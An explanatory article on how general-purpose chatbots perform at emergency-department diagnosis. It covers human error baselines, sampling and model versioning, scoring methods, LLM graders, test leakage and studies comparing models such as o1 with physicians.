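# Chatbots in emergency-department diagnosis: accuracy, change between model versions, and monitoring in clinical use

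## Emergency diagnosis and the chatbots used for it

An emergency department (ED) is the hospital unit that receives unscheduled patients. Its doctors have to work out quickly what might be wrong, often knowing little about the patient. Since late 2022, they have been able to use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to help. A doctor enters notes about a patient, and the chatbot lists conditions that could explain the illness. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text. The companies that supply these models revise and replace them often, so a chatbot that a hospital tested in spring may run on a different model by autumn, sometimes under the same name.

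### One visit, stage by stage

Americans made about 155 million ED visits in 2022, according to the CDC's *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, which samples hospital records across the country. Half of the patients first saw a clinician within about 16 minutes, and the most common length of stay was two to four hours. In *From Triage to Discharge*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026) divide a visit into triage, assessment and disposition, which is the decision to admit the patient or send them home. What the staff know changes a great deal between triage and disposition.

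Suppose a 58-year-old man walks into an emergency department with chest pain. A triage nurse asks what brought him in, measures his pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level, and decides how urgently he needs a doctor. In the United States, the nurse will probably use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association (ENA) says about 94% of US hospitals use it. Triage nurses mostly follow a protocol and do not try to diagnose. At this point, the record contains only the man's age, an hour of chest pain, some vital signs and an urgency level, and dozens of conditions could fit that description.

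Then a doctor sees him. He says the pain started after a large dinner and spreads to his back. He smokes and has high blood pressure. An electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, looks normal. The doctor forms a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's illness. The list might be acid reflux, heart attack, a strained muscle, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). Reflux, ranked first, is the leading diagnosis. Heart attack, embolism and dissection are cannot-miss diagnoses, conditions that do grave harm if overlooked. They stay on the list even when they are unlikely, and they largely determine which tests the doctor orders. A doctor who believes the patient has reflux may therefore still reasonably spend hours checking for aortic dissection.

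The man has a chest CT scan and two blood tests, some hours apart, for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Each result moves conditions up or down the list. All are normal, and he goes home with a recorded diagnosis of "chest pain" and advice to see his own doctor, who settles on reflux a week later. If the scan had shown a tear, he would have gone to surgery, and the hospital would have recorded a firm diagnosis when it discharged him days later. Most emergency visits end without admission. In California in 2023, 86% did, according to the California Hospital Association.

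A chatbot could receive this man's notes at any of these points. Diagnosing him from the triage note would be a very different task from diagnosing him from the completed ED record.

### How often emergency diagnosis goes wrong

The usual human baseline comes from *Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) that drew on 279 studies. It estimates that 5.7% of ED visits involve at least one diagnostic error (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 7.1%), 2.0% involve preventable harm, and 0.3% involve serious harm, meaning permanent disability or death. If those rates hold for the 130 million yearly visits the review assumes, American EDs make 7.4 million diagnostic errors a year, and about 250,000 people die from them.

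Rates for individual conditions varied widely around the average. Doctors missed 1.5% of heart attacks but 56% of spinal abscesses. They missed 17% of strokes overall, 4% when the patient came in with weakness and 40% when the complaint was dizziness. Fifteen conditions accounted for about two-thirds of the serious harm, with stroke, heart attack and disease of the aorta at the top.

Emergency physicians immediately disputed the estimate. In EMRA's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), nine professional bodies objected that the 5.7% came from one Spanish and one Swiss hospital, where doctors train differently. They also objected that the Swiss researchers had measured disagreement with the final inpatient diagnosis, when an ED diagnosis is often meant to be only preliminary. By that measure, the man with reflux would count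 as misdiagnosed, even though his doctor wrote "chest pain" because the ED's job was to rule out causes that might kill him. The signatories objected even more strongly to the estimate of deaths, which they said came from a single patient in a Canadian study. In a reply quoted in Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the review team said that two independent studies supported a death rate of 0.2% to 0.3%.

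The disagreement is partly about what counts as a diagnostic error. The US National Academies define it as any failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate that explanation (Mahajan, 2024, *From diagnostic errors to diagnostic excellence in emergency care*). The nine bodies think this definition fits emergency medicine badly.

Later studies avoid some of these problems but measure something narrower. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) examined 302,837 hospital admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions and checked how many of the patients had left an ED within the previous nine days. After subtracting the visits that similar people make anyway, they estimated 3.2% overall and 15.6% for spinal abscess. They call these potential errors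 because they had billing claims but no medical charts. In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) followed 515 patients in Switzerland from the ED to a medical ward. They found a discrepancy in 10.1%, not counting cases in which nobody could reasonably have made the diagnosis in the ED. They avoid the word "error" because a diagnosis can change without anyone having made a mistake.

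These percentages have different denominators: all visits, admissions for ten conditions, and admissions to one kind of ward. I would use the 5.7% only as an order-of-magnitude estimate of human error. Tests of chatbots typically measure how often they name the right disease, and the 5.7% does not mean that emergency doctors do so 94.3% of the time.

### From a note to a list of diagnoses

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the doctor's note and a request for a differential diagnosis, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. Many current models first write out their reasoning, which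 they generate in the same way.

The scores depend on the model's training, first on a very large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. The model doesn't have to calculate separately how likely each condition is, such as 60% for reflux and 2% for dissection. It lists a condition first because text with that condition first was probable, given the note and its training. The order can closely match medical likelihood, but testing is needed to show whether it does.

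The software draws tokens at random, rather than always taking the one with the highest score, mostly because the result reads better. Text built only from top-scoring tokens tends to be flat and repetitive, and people who ask for a second draft of a letter want it to differ from the first. In diagnosis, this randomness means that the same note can produce two different lists of possible diagnoses. Early draws matter most because every later token depends on the text before it.

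The temperature setting controls how much the draw favours the high scorers. If token *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three diagnoses could open the list for the man with chest pain, that each is a single token, and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0.

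| Temperature | Reflux (score 2) | Heart attack (score 1) | Aortic dissection (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, about a third of runs would open with something other than reflux, even with the same model and note. At 0.5, the share falls to about one in eight. The formula does not work at zero, so software takes the top-scoring token instead. This removes the random draw but not every source of variation. A low temperature does not in itself improve accuracy. If the top-scoring diagnosis is wrong, the model will give that wrong answer more often. Some models that reason at length before they answer do not let customers change the temperature.

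### Product, interface, snapshot and alias

ChatGPT is a product that can run on different models. When a doctor uses it in a browser, the vendor chooses the model or offers a short menu of models. The vendor also adds material that the doctor does not see, including standing instructions and possibly search results or details from earlier conversations. The vendor can change any of this without changing the model itself.

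Hospitals can also reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. The hospital's own programmers write the instructions, specify the model and, where the vendor allows it, set the temperature. Arnett, chief editor of the hospital-technology magazine *24×7*, reports that Boston Children's Hospital built its "Internal GPT" this way. It runs on Microsoft's cloud service and uses OpenAI's models, and about a third of its early users were clinicians.

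The model name that programmers put in the request affects when the model can change. A release is a version of a model that the vendor names and publishes. A snapshot is a release with a dated identifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that the vendor says will stay the same until it is retired. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the vendor can point at a different snapshot at any time, so software that calls one may get a new model without any change to the hospital's code. Software that calls a snapshot keeps the same model until the retirement date, when somebody must choose a successor. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher in Munich whom Arnett interviewed, advises hospitals to ask vendors whether the model version can be held fixed, whether the vendor announces updates, and whether changes can be tested or undone.

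### Use by emergency doctors

Good surveys of AI use among emergency doctors specifically date from 2024 and 2025. Shy, Baloescu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 658 American emergency physicians between September 2024 and February 2025 for *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 31% used AI tools from outside their hospital's systems, and nearly two-thirds of that group named language tools like ChatGPT. Only 4% reported that their hospital's own software offered AI help with diagnosis. Fewer than 2% of the professional college's members answered, so people with strong views about AI may well be over-represented. In *Real-World Usage and Perceptions of LLMs Among Emergency Physicians*, Okada, Nakanishi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 362 emergency physicians in Japan in mid-2025 and found that 80% had used large language models. Of those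 users, 43% gave clinical decision support as one purpose, though personal and academic uses were more common.

The figures for 2026 cover all specialties and are much higher. In a March survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, ChatGPT ranked first among their AI tools, at 83%, according to *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* from the market-research firm eMarketer. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, a chatbot built for medicine that answers from the literature and links to its sources, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis made up 13.9% of the queries in that study, a smaller share than treatment. The Miami Herald reports that OpenAI now has a ChatGPT for Clinicians.

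Doctors seem to use chatbots informally in EDs. *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) describes individual doctors making their own choices based on how much risk they will tolerate. One of them, Hashim Kareemi of Vancouver General Hospital, has occasionally tried general chatbots and often found them accurate, but he does not want ChatGPT in routine clinical use and prefers OpenEvidence, whose links he can check. Another, Alister Martin of Massachusetts General Hospital, would rather have a summary of the patient's chart than a suggested diagnosis. None of the 46 papers that Srirag and colleagues reviewed described a system in clinical use within an ED's workflow.

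Whether a program counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company that sells software to detect bleeding in brain scans declares that use, and must support it with evidence and control later changes to the software. Such software is also far easier to test than a general-purpose chatbot, because it has one task and a fixed kind of input. The chatbot's vendor doesn't claim that it can make emergency diagnoses, and so can sell it without a regulator reviewing how well it diagnoses. What duties then fall on the hospital is a separate legal question.

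Such a program can also be much harder to introduce in a hospital than ChatGPT, which needs only a browser. Kerstin de Wit, an emergency physician at Queen's University in Canada, told Glauser about a program she had developed to flag patients at risk of pulmonary embolism. She had validated it on past records but had not found a hospital willing to do the technical work of connecting it to live records.

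## What counts as a correct diagnosis in a test

A chatbot's measured accuracy depends partly on what researchers count as a correct diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and scored the same answers in three ways. The model's leading diagnosis was right in 52% of cases, and the right diagnosis appeared somewhere on its list in 78.3%. When the researchers also accepted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful, the figure rose to 97.9%.

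### Rank and closeness

Leading-diagnosis accuracy is the share of cases in which the condition ranked first matches the reference diagnosis, which the test treats as true. Top-three and top-five accuracy are the shares in which the reference diagnosis is among the first three or the first five. Counting more diagnoses from the same answers can raise the figure but never lower it, and the figure rises faster for some models than for others. In *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*, Hirosawa, Kawamura and colleagues (2023) scored the same lists three ways, using 52 cases that their hospital department in Japan had published.

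| | Leading diagnosis | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 60% | 81% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 42% | 65% | 73% |
| Physicians | 50% | 67% | 75% |

The newer ChatGPT got nine more cases right than the older one when only the leading diagnosis counted, but only five more when any of the top ten counted. A looser criterion can make the difference between two models look much smaller.

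Long lists also reward guessing. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the opening of 50 *New England Journal* cases, about 40 words of a typical 1,080. The model still got 42% of them right when any of ten diagnoses counted, compared with 14% when any of three counted and 12% when only its leading diagnosis did. Forty words hold little more than an age, a sex and a complaint, so much of the top-ten credit probably comes from guessing the sorts of disease the journal tends to publish.

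The Bond score measures how close the diagnoses on a list come to the correct one, rather than where the correct one ranks. The scale has no score of 1. Bond, Schwartz and colleagues used it to compare four older diagnostic programs in *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (2012). Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman applied it to GPT-4 in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (2023) and gave an example of each score.

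| Score | What the list contains | True diagnosis | What GPT-4 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis | Brain inflammation from Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
| 4 | Something very close | Heart-muscle infection with *Listeria* bacteria | Lyme carditis, giant cell myocarditis, viral myocarditis and others |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | Infection with *Erysipelothrix* bacteria | Other bacterial skin infections |
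| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Brain inflammation caused by amyloid in blood vessels | Autoimmune encephalitis and others |
| 0 | Nothing close | A rare form of dermatomyositis | Valley fever, lupus and others |

Many researchers count a 4 or 5 as correct, which can be generous. Doctors treat *Listeria* with antibiotics, but they treat giant cell myocarditis, second on GPT-4's list, by suppressing the immune system. Hirosawa and colleagues counted a near miss only if it would have led to prompt and appropriate treatment, a rule that suits emergency care better.

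The Bond score also ignores the order of the diagnoses. In the *Erysipelothrix* case, o1-preview listed anthrax first and the correct infection third, and its answer scored 5 (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, preprint).

Researchers need a separate measure to show whether the model listed the conditions that could kill the patient. Before the test, a panel of doctors writes down these cannot-miss diagnoses for each case, and the researchers then calculate what share of them the model listed. On 18 teaching cases, with only the triage information, Brodeur and colleagues found a median share of 0.92 for o1-preview, which was not significantly higher than GPT-4's or the doctors'. A model can raise its share by listing every dangerous disease it can, so the figure means little unless the researchers also limit the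 length of the list.

### A kidney stone, scored several ways

Suppose a man of 65 comes in with sudden pain in his side. The reference diagnosis is renal colic, the pain a stone causes as it moves from the kidney to the bladder. The model lists, in order, ruptured aortic aneurysm (a burst in the body's main artery), ureteral stone and pyelonephritis (a kidney infection). The panel has named the aneurysm and the infection as cannot-miss diagnoses. The right-hand column shows the result if the model swapped its first two diagnoses.

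| Scoring rule | Aneurysm first | Stone first |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis, synonyms accepted | Wrong | Right |
| Top three, synonyms accepted | Right | Right |
| Top three, only the words "renal colic" accepted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bond score | 5, or 4 from a strict grader | 5, or 4 from a strict grader |
| Share of cannot-miss diagnoses listed | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A strict grader might give a 4 because "ureteral stone" names the cause and "renal colic" names the pain. The model's perfect score on cannot-miss diagnoses also depends on which ones the panel listed. If the panel had also listed a blocked artery to the bowel, the model would have scored 2 of 3 instead of 2 of 2.

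The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis* contains 45 vignettes (written patient cases used as tests) and the replies of an early version of ChatGPT. In one case, a 45-year-old man had a kidney stone. ChatGPT mentioned an abdominal aortic aneurysm first and kidney stones second, and the graders marked the diagnosis as correct in the top three.

There is a good case for listing the aneurysm first for the man of 65, because a ruptured aneurysm can feel like a kidney stone and kill within hours, and a bedside ultrasound can look for it in minutes. In a man of 25, an aneurysm is so unlikely that listing it first would mostly waste the doctor's attention. If a model lists it first for everyone with pain in the side, its first diagnosis contains no information about the particular patient. A more useful answer would rank conditions by likelihood and mark the dangerous ones separately. Bond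 and colleagues set a similar requirement in 2012, when they considered only programs that ranked diagnoses or indicated the critical ones.

Leading-diagnosis accuracy is a fair measure only if the researchers told the model to rank diagnoses by likelihood, as Kanjee and colleagues did. In the kidney stone case, ChatGPT was asked only what was "likely causing his symptoms", and it listed possible causes in a sentence without saying they were in any order.

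### Who decides whether two names match

Keyword matching is the simplest way to grade. A program searches the model's list for the reference diagnosis or synonyms that the researchers supplied, and it gives the same result every time. It fails when the model uses a name the researchers did not include. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test that draws on 154,834 emergency visits, gives the example of "CAD" for coronary artery disease. Converting the model's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis to billing codes helps with synonyms but loses detail. In the *EarlyDx* data, one code category, for fractures of the wrist and hand, covers 210 distinct diagnoses.

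Physicians can recognise synonyms, but they disagree about how close an answer must be to count as correct. In *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, ChatGPT named the trigger of the illness in two cases, and the graders accepted only one of the answers. They accepted a respiratory infection that can worsen asthma as the explanation for a woman's asthma attack, but rejected contaminated food as the explanation for a boy's hemolytic uremic syndrome, a dangerous complication of some food-borne infections. According to the appendix, other clinicians might decide differently.

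In a blinded test, the graders don't know whether a list came from a model or a doctor. Chatbots and doctors write differently, so for the Boston emergency cases in their study, Brodeur and colleagues used software to reduce every answer to a plain ranked list. Their two graders could rarely tell the models' lists from the doctors', but they gave the same Bond score to only 54% of the lists. In the study by Kanjee and colleagues, the figure was 66%. Graders agree more often on a yes-or-no question. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2024), two physicians who only had to decide whether the right diagnosis was on a list agreed on 88.8% of 1,176 lists.

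Raw agreement can mislead if nearly every answer deserves the same mark, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers on which the graders agreed, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians grade the test plans that o1-preview proposed, the physicians agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26 because almost every plan got top marks.

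A second language model can grade thousands of lists in the time a physician needs for a few. In the 2024 study by Hirosawa and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the physicians on 82.1% of the lists. It missed 189 of the 825 correct diagnoses and accepted 21 that the physicians had rejected, so it counted the right diagnosis in only 56% of the lists, compared with 70% by the physicians' count.

Newer models do this narrow task much better. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked GPT-5.1 on several such tasks, including finding a diagnosis's position in a list. The model's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was at least 0.97.

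It is harder to judge how close an answer is to the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues compared three leading models' marks with physicians' marks for the same answers to *New England Journal* cases. The physicians' marks averaged 88%, GPT-5's 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77% and Claude Opus 4.6's 71%. On the Boston emergency cases, however, Claude gave higher marks than the physicians, so a hospital couldn't correct Claude's marks by adding a fixed amount. Training a smaller model on 2 to 46 physician-graded cases per task raised its agreement with physicians on the journal cases from 82% to 92%.

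The choice of grader can change which model ranks first. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) found Gemini 2.5 best when GPT-4.1 did the grading, and GPT-4.1 best in a separate set of experiments graded by GPT-4 Turbo. One possible cause is that models favour their own answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns of this risk, but Buckley and colleagues looked for such favouritism and found no systematic sign of it.

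Agreement between physicians sets a rough ceiling on how well any grader can do. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between models and physicians of 0.47 to 0.71 on complex tasks such as diagnosis, about the same as agreement between physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model grader against physicians separately for each thing it grades, which seems right. A hospital that compares two tests should also use the same version of the grader for both, because a different version may change the score even when the chatbot hasn't changed.

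### Errors in the reference diagnosis

All of these methods assume that the reference diagnosis is true. If it is wrong for 10 out of 100 patients, a model that diagnoses all 100 correctly would score 90%, while a model that repeats what the doctor wrote in the notes could score 100% because the doctor's 10 mistakes would be counted as correct.

The reference diagnosis can also be true but impossible to reach from the information the model was given. Li and colleagues had a language model compare 242,729 diagnoses, recorded for emergency visits that ended in admission, with the evidence available at admission. Four clinicians later re-audited its judgments. The evidence fully supported 32.7% of the diagnoses and partly supported 37.0%. The remaining 30.4% had no support, often because they depended on later results, such as a bacterial culture, or on records from another hospital. Marking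 a model wrong for missing those would be unfair, and the main EarlyDx score counts only the fully supported diagnoses.

This kind of cleaning changes which patients are in the test. Li and colleagues also removed diagnoses that only name a symptom. The man with reflux from the previous section would be excluded because his record said "chest pain". He would also be excluded because he went home, yet patients who go home without a firm diagnosis are a large part of emergency medicine.

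Billing codes are also an imperfect standard, because they don't list every condition a patient has. Sarvari and Al-fagih used them as the correct diagnoses for 1,000 hospital admissions, with about 14 diagnoses each. They couldn't tell whether an extra diagnosis from a model was a mistake, so they didn't count extras. In one prompt, they told the models to "suggest as many potential diagnoses as possible". Gemini 2.5's hit rate of 97.4% shows that it missed few of the billed conditions that the grader thought it could have found, but it doesn't measure how many wrong diagnoses the model also gave.

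To establish the correct diagnosis, careful researchers have doctors read the whole record, including follow-up visits, as Brodeur and colleagues did for their Boston cases. This is slow, and some cases have no single right answer. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), panels of five emergency physicians judged how urgently people needed care in 667 cases, and in 217 of them the physicians disagreed too much for the researchers to settle on one answer. The panels were judging urgency rather than diagnosis, but a test that accepted only one answer in those cases would mark some reasonable answers as wrong.

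### Invented cases, published cases and real notes

Test cases come from three main sources: invented vignettes, published case reports and real clinical notes. Researchers or examiners write the vignettes, usually with a clear story and the relevant facts already picked out. These can be too easy to show differences between good models. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* reports that the model's leading diagnosis was right in 44 of 45 vignettes, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher. Published case reports are harder, but doctors tend to publish cases because they are unusual. Kanjee and colleagues call the *New England Journal* cases diagnostic puzzles. Real notes, with their abbreviations, gaps and irrelevant detail, come closest to the work of an ED.

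Researchers then decide what information to withhold. *Computer-assisted diagnosis* removed all test results from its heart-attack vignette, including an electrocardiogram with typical signs of the condition, to imitate a patient asking for advice at home. Hirosawa and colleagues left the test results in their 2023 vignettes. Both choices are reasonable, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

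Real notes can already contain the diagnosis. In EarlyDx, 43% of the fully supported diagnoses appeared word for word in the material the model received, for example in a radiology report. Models without special training found 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of the diagnoses they had to infer. A high score on complete ED notes may therefore largely reflect careful reading rather than the ability to work out what is wrong, though careful reading is still useful to a busy doctor.

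Shieh, Tran and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect of the source directly in *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0’s test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*. They tested the model on questions from a US medical licensing exam and on published case reports of the same 63 diseases. It got 85.7% of the exam questions right and 74.6% of the case reports. The model is now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but people still cite the gap as evidence that chatbots do worse on realistic cases.

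The comparison between exam questions and case reports can't support that conclusion. The exam questions were multiple choice, while for the case reports ChatGPT had to propose three diagnoses itself, without the most revealing test results, which the researchers had removed. Only 33 of the study's original 109 exam questions asked for a diagnosis, so at least 30 of the 63 matched questions must have asked about something else, such as treatment. The gap is seven cases, and if the two sets were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

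The study reports that ChatGPT's top diagnosis was correct in 70.2% of cases, but that rate covers only the 47 case reports in which the right answer was somewhere on its list (33 of 47). Across all 63 case reports, the top diagnosis was correct in 52%.

### Leakage of test cases into training data

A model's training data may include a published case and its answer, which researchers call leakage or contamination. A test that uses the case then partly measures the model's memory instead of its ability to diagnose new patients, whose cases won't be in the training data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) cites a growing literature in which researchers find that leakage is widespread and inflates scores.

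The usual check for leakage, meaning that the model saw the test cases in training, compares its accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ends. Brodeur and colleagues found o1-preview right on 79.8% of the earlier cases (87 of 109) and 73.5% of the later ones (25 of 34), a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few later cases, the result is compatible with no leakage or with leakage that added 20 percentage points. Shieh and colleagues had only nine later cases, too few to tell whether leakage had occurred.

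Hirosawa and colleagues also compared open-access reports with paywalled ones, reasoning that a model would have seen more of the free ones. They found no significant difference. This check is weak too, because the title and abstract of a paywalled report are normally free to read and often give the diagnosis.

Researchers can also test for memorised text by giving the model the first half of a case, asking it to continue, and measuring how closely its words match the real second half. *MedFact* (2025) applied this test to a set of Chinese medical texts and found negligible overlap for every model. A close match would be strong evidence of leakage, but a poor match is weaker evidence against it. A model can learn which disease explained an odd combination of symptoms without being able to reproduce the report.

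Cases that the model cannot have seen are safer to use. Brodeur and colleagues included six vignettes that their owners have never released, to prevent memorisation, and Buckley and colleagues used journal cases published after the models they tested had been trained. Recent publication doesn't help if the chatbot can search the web during the test, because it may find the article. A hospital's own records are better protected, provided nobody has published them or given them to a vendor for training.

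## How accurate the chatbots are on emergency cases

In studies of real emergency cases, leading chatbots have named the right diagnosis about as often as doctors who read the same notes, and sometimes more often. In nearly all of these studies, though, someone else had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and written down the results. Chatbots do worse when they have to choose what information to gather.

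### The first studies

In 2023, Hidde ten Berg and colleagues gave ChatGPT the notes that doctors at a Dutch teaching hospital had written when 30 patients first arrived in the ED. The researchers tested both versions then available, the free 3.5 and the paid 4.0, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe's *EUSEM*, a report from that year's European emergency medicine congress. Each patient turned out to have a single proven diagnosis, which makes scoring easy but leaves out many ordinary visits. Physician's Weekly reports that ChatGPT did about as well as the ED's own doctors. With 30 patients, one more correct answer raises the score by over three percentage points, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

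Hoppe, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT With GPT-4 Outperforms Emergency Department Physicians in Diagnostic Accuracy*, studied 100 adults admitted through a Munich hospital's ED in January 2023. They took each patient's history, medication and test results from the letter the ED resident (a doctor in specialist training) had written, entered them into ChatGPT and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Senior physicians then compared ChatGPT's answer and the resident's with the discharge diagnosis, without knowing which was which. They gave two points for a correct diagnosis and one for a partly correct one.

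GPT-4 averaged 1.76 points, compared with 1.59 for the residents and 1.51 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was at least partly right for 97 patients, the residents for 93 and GPT-3.5 for 90. These figures imply that GPT-4 was fully right for 79 patients, the residents for 66 and GPT-3.5 for 61.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the residents. ChatGPT worked from findings they had collected, and Hoppe and colleagues concede that a resident may have considered several diagnoses but written down only the most likely one. Still, some of the residents' errors were real. One resident attributed a patient's chest pain to a heart attack despite a history of lung cancer, and only GPT-4 raised the cancer as a possible cause.

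Much of ChatGPT's success in Munich probably came from the quality of those letters. Hoppe and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 study by Fraser and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT only the symptoms that ED patients reported. Its first three diagnoses included the right one in only about half of the cases. The two studies had different patients and scoring rules, so the size of the gap means little, but one would expect ChatGPT to do worse with only reported symptoms, because patients can't describe findings such as an electrocardiogram.

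The first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, found that it did not always recognise emergencies, according to Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026). That is a serious problem for someone at home deciding whether to go to hospital. The result is less relevant to a doctor using a chatbot in the ED, where the patient has already arrived and a nurse has measured their vital signs.

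### The Boston experiment

The best-known ED test is part of a study that Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026. They randomly chose patients who had been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care through the ED of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period. The final analysis included 76 patients.

The researchers copied the notes from three points in each patient's visit:

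- **Triage.** The nurse's note, the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and a presumptive diagnosis.
- **After the ED doctor's evaluation.** The history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, along with the doctor's written reasoning.
- **Admission.** The ward team's own history, examination, assessment and plan.

Two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, read these notes and gave a differential diagnosis of up to five conditions at each point. Two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) in internal medicine did the same. Two other internists established the reference diagnosis from each patient's whole record, then graded every list on the Bond scale without knowing who or what had produced it. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it (a score of 4 or 5), with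 the number of patients in brackets.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the ED doctor's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at triage and after the ED doctor's evaluation, but not at admission, where o1 was right for only two more patients than the better physician. All of these figures are imprecise because the sample was only 76 patients. The 67.1%, for example, has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

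It makes sense that the gap narrowed, because by admission the notes contained another doctor's assessment, and much of the task was to judge whether it was right. At triage there was little to go on except a complaint and some vital signs, and a model trained on a vast amount of medical text can readily list five plausible causes. Even so, for a third of the patients, o1's list at triage contained neither the right diagnosis nor anything very close to it.

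The graders agreed on 54% of Bond scores (kappa 0.51) and settled their differences by discussion. The percentages in the table depend only on whether a list scored at least 4, and the graders may well have agreed on that more often than on the exact score. Their disagreements are unlikely to have favoured the model, because they could rarely tell its lists from the doctors'. A different pair of graders could still have moved all the percentages up or down.

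One of the cases shows how such a second opinion might help. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, describes a patient with a pulmonary embolism who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, but the model correctly linked the decline to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

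### What the critics said

Several news headlines, including one that NPR later corrected, said that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objected in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that the comparison included no emergency doctors. The two physicians were internists, who seldom have to form a differential diagnosis from a triage note. They did relatively badly at the two points where emergency doctors normally take the lead, but one of them almost matched o1 at admission, where internists usually take over.

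Panthagani also argued that the test rewarded the wrong thing. An emergency doctor's main aim is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, so a short list of possible diagnoses for chest pain will favour rare, dangerous conditions and may leave out heartburn. If the patient has heartburn, the list scores badly even though the doctor has done the job properly.

This experiment can't show how emergency doctors would have scored. They might have done better than the internists because they are used to working with sparse information, or worse because they tend to list dangerous conditions. That tendency would probably have had only a modest effect in Boston, where every patient was ill enough to be admitted and a minor condition such as heartburn can't often have been the correct diagnosis.

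Panthagani would rather know how often a model misses a deadly diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues do not report this rate for their 76 patients, but they acknowledge as a limitation that the newer model was not clearly better than earlier ones at listing the cannot-miss diagnoses in their teaching cases.

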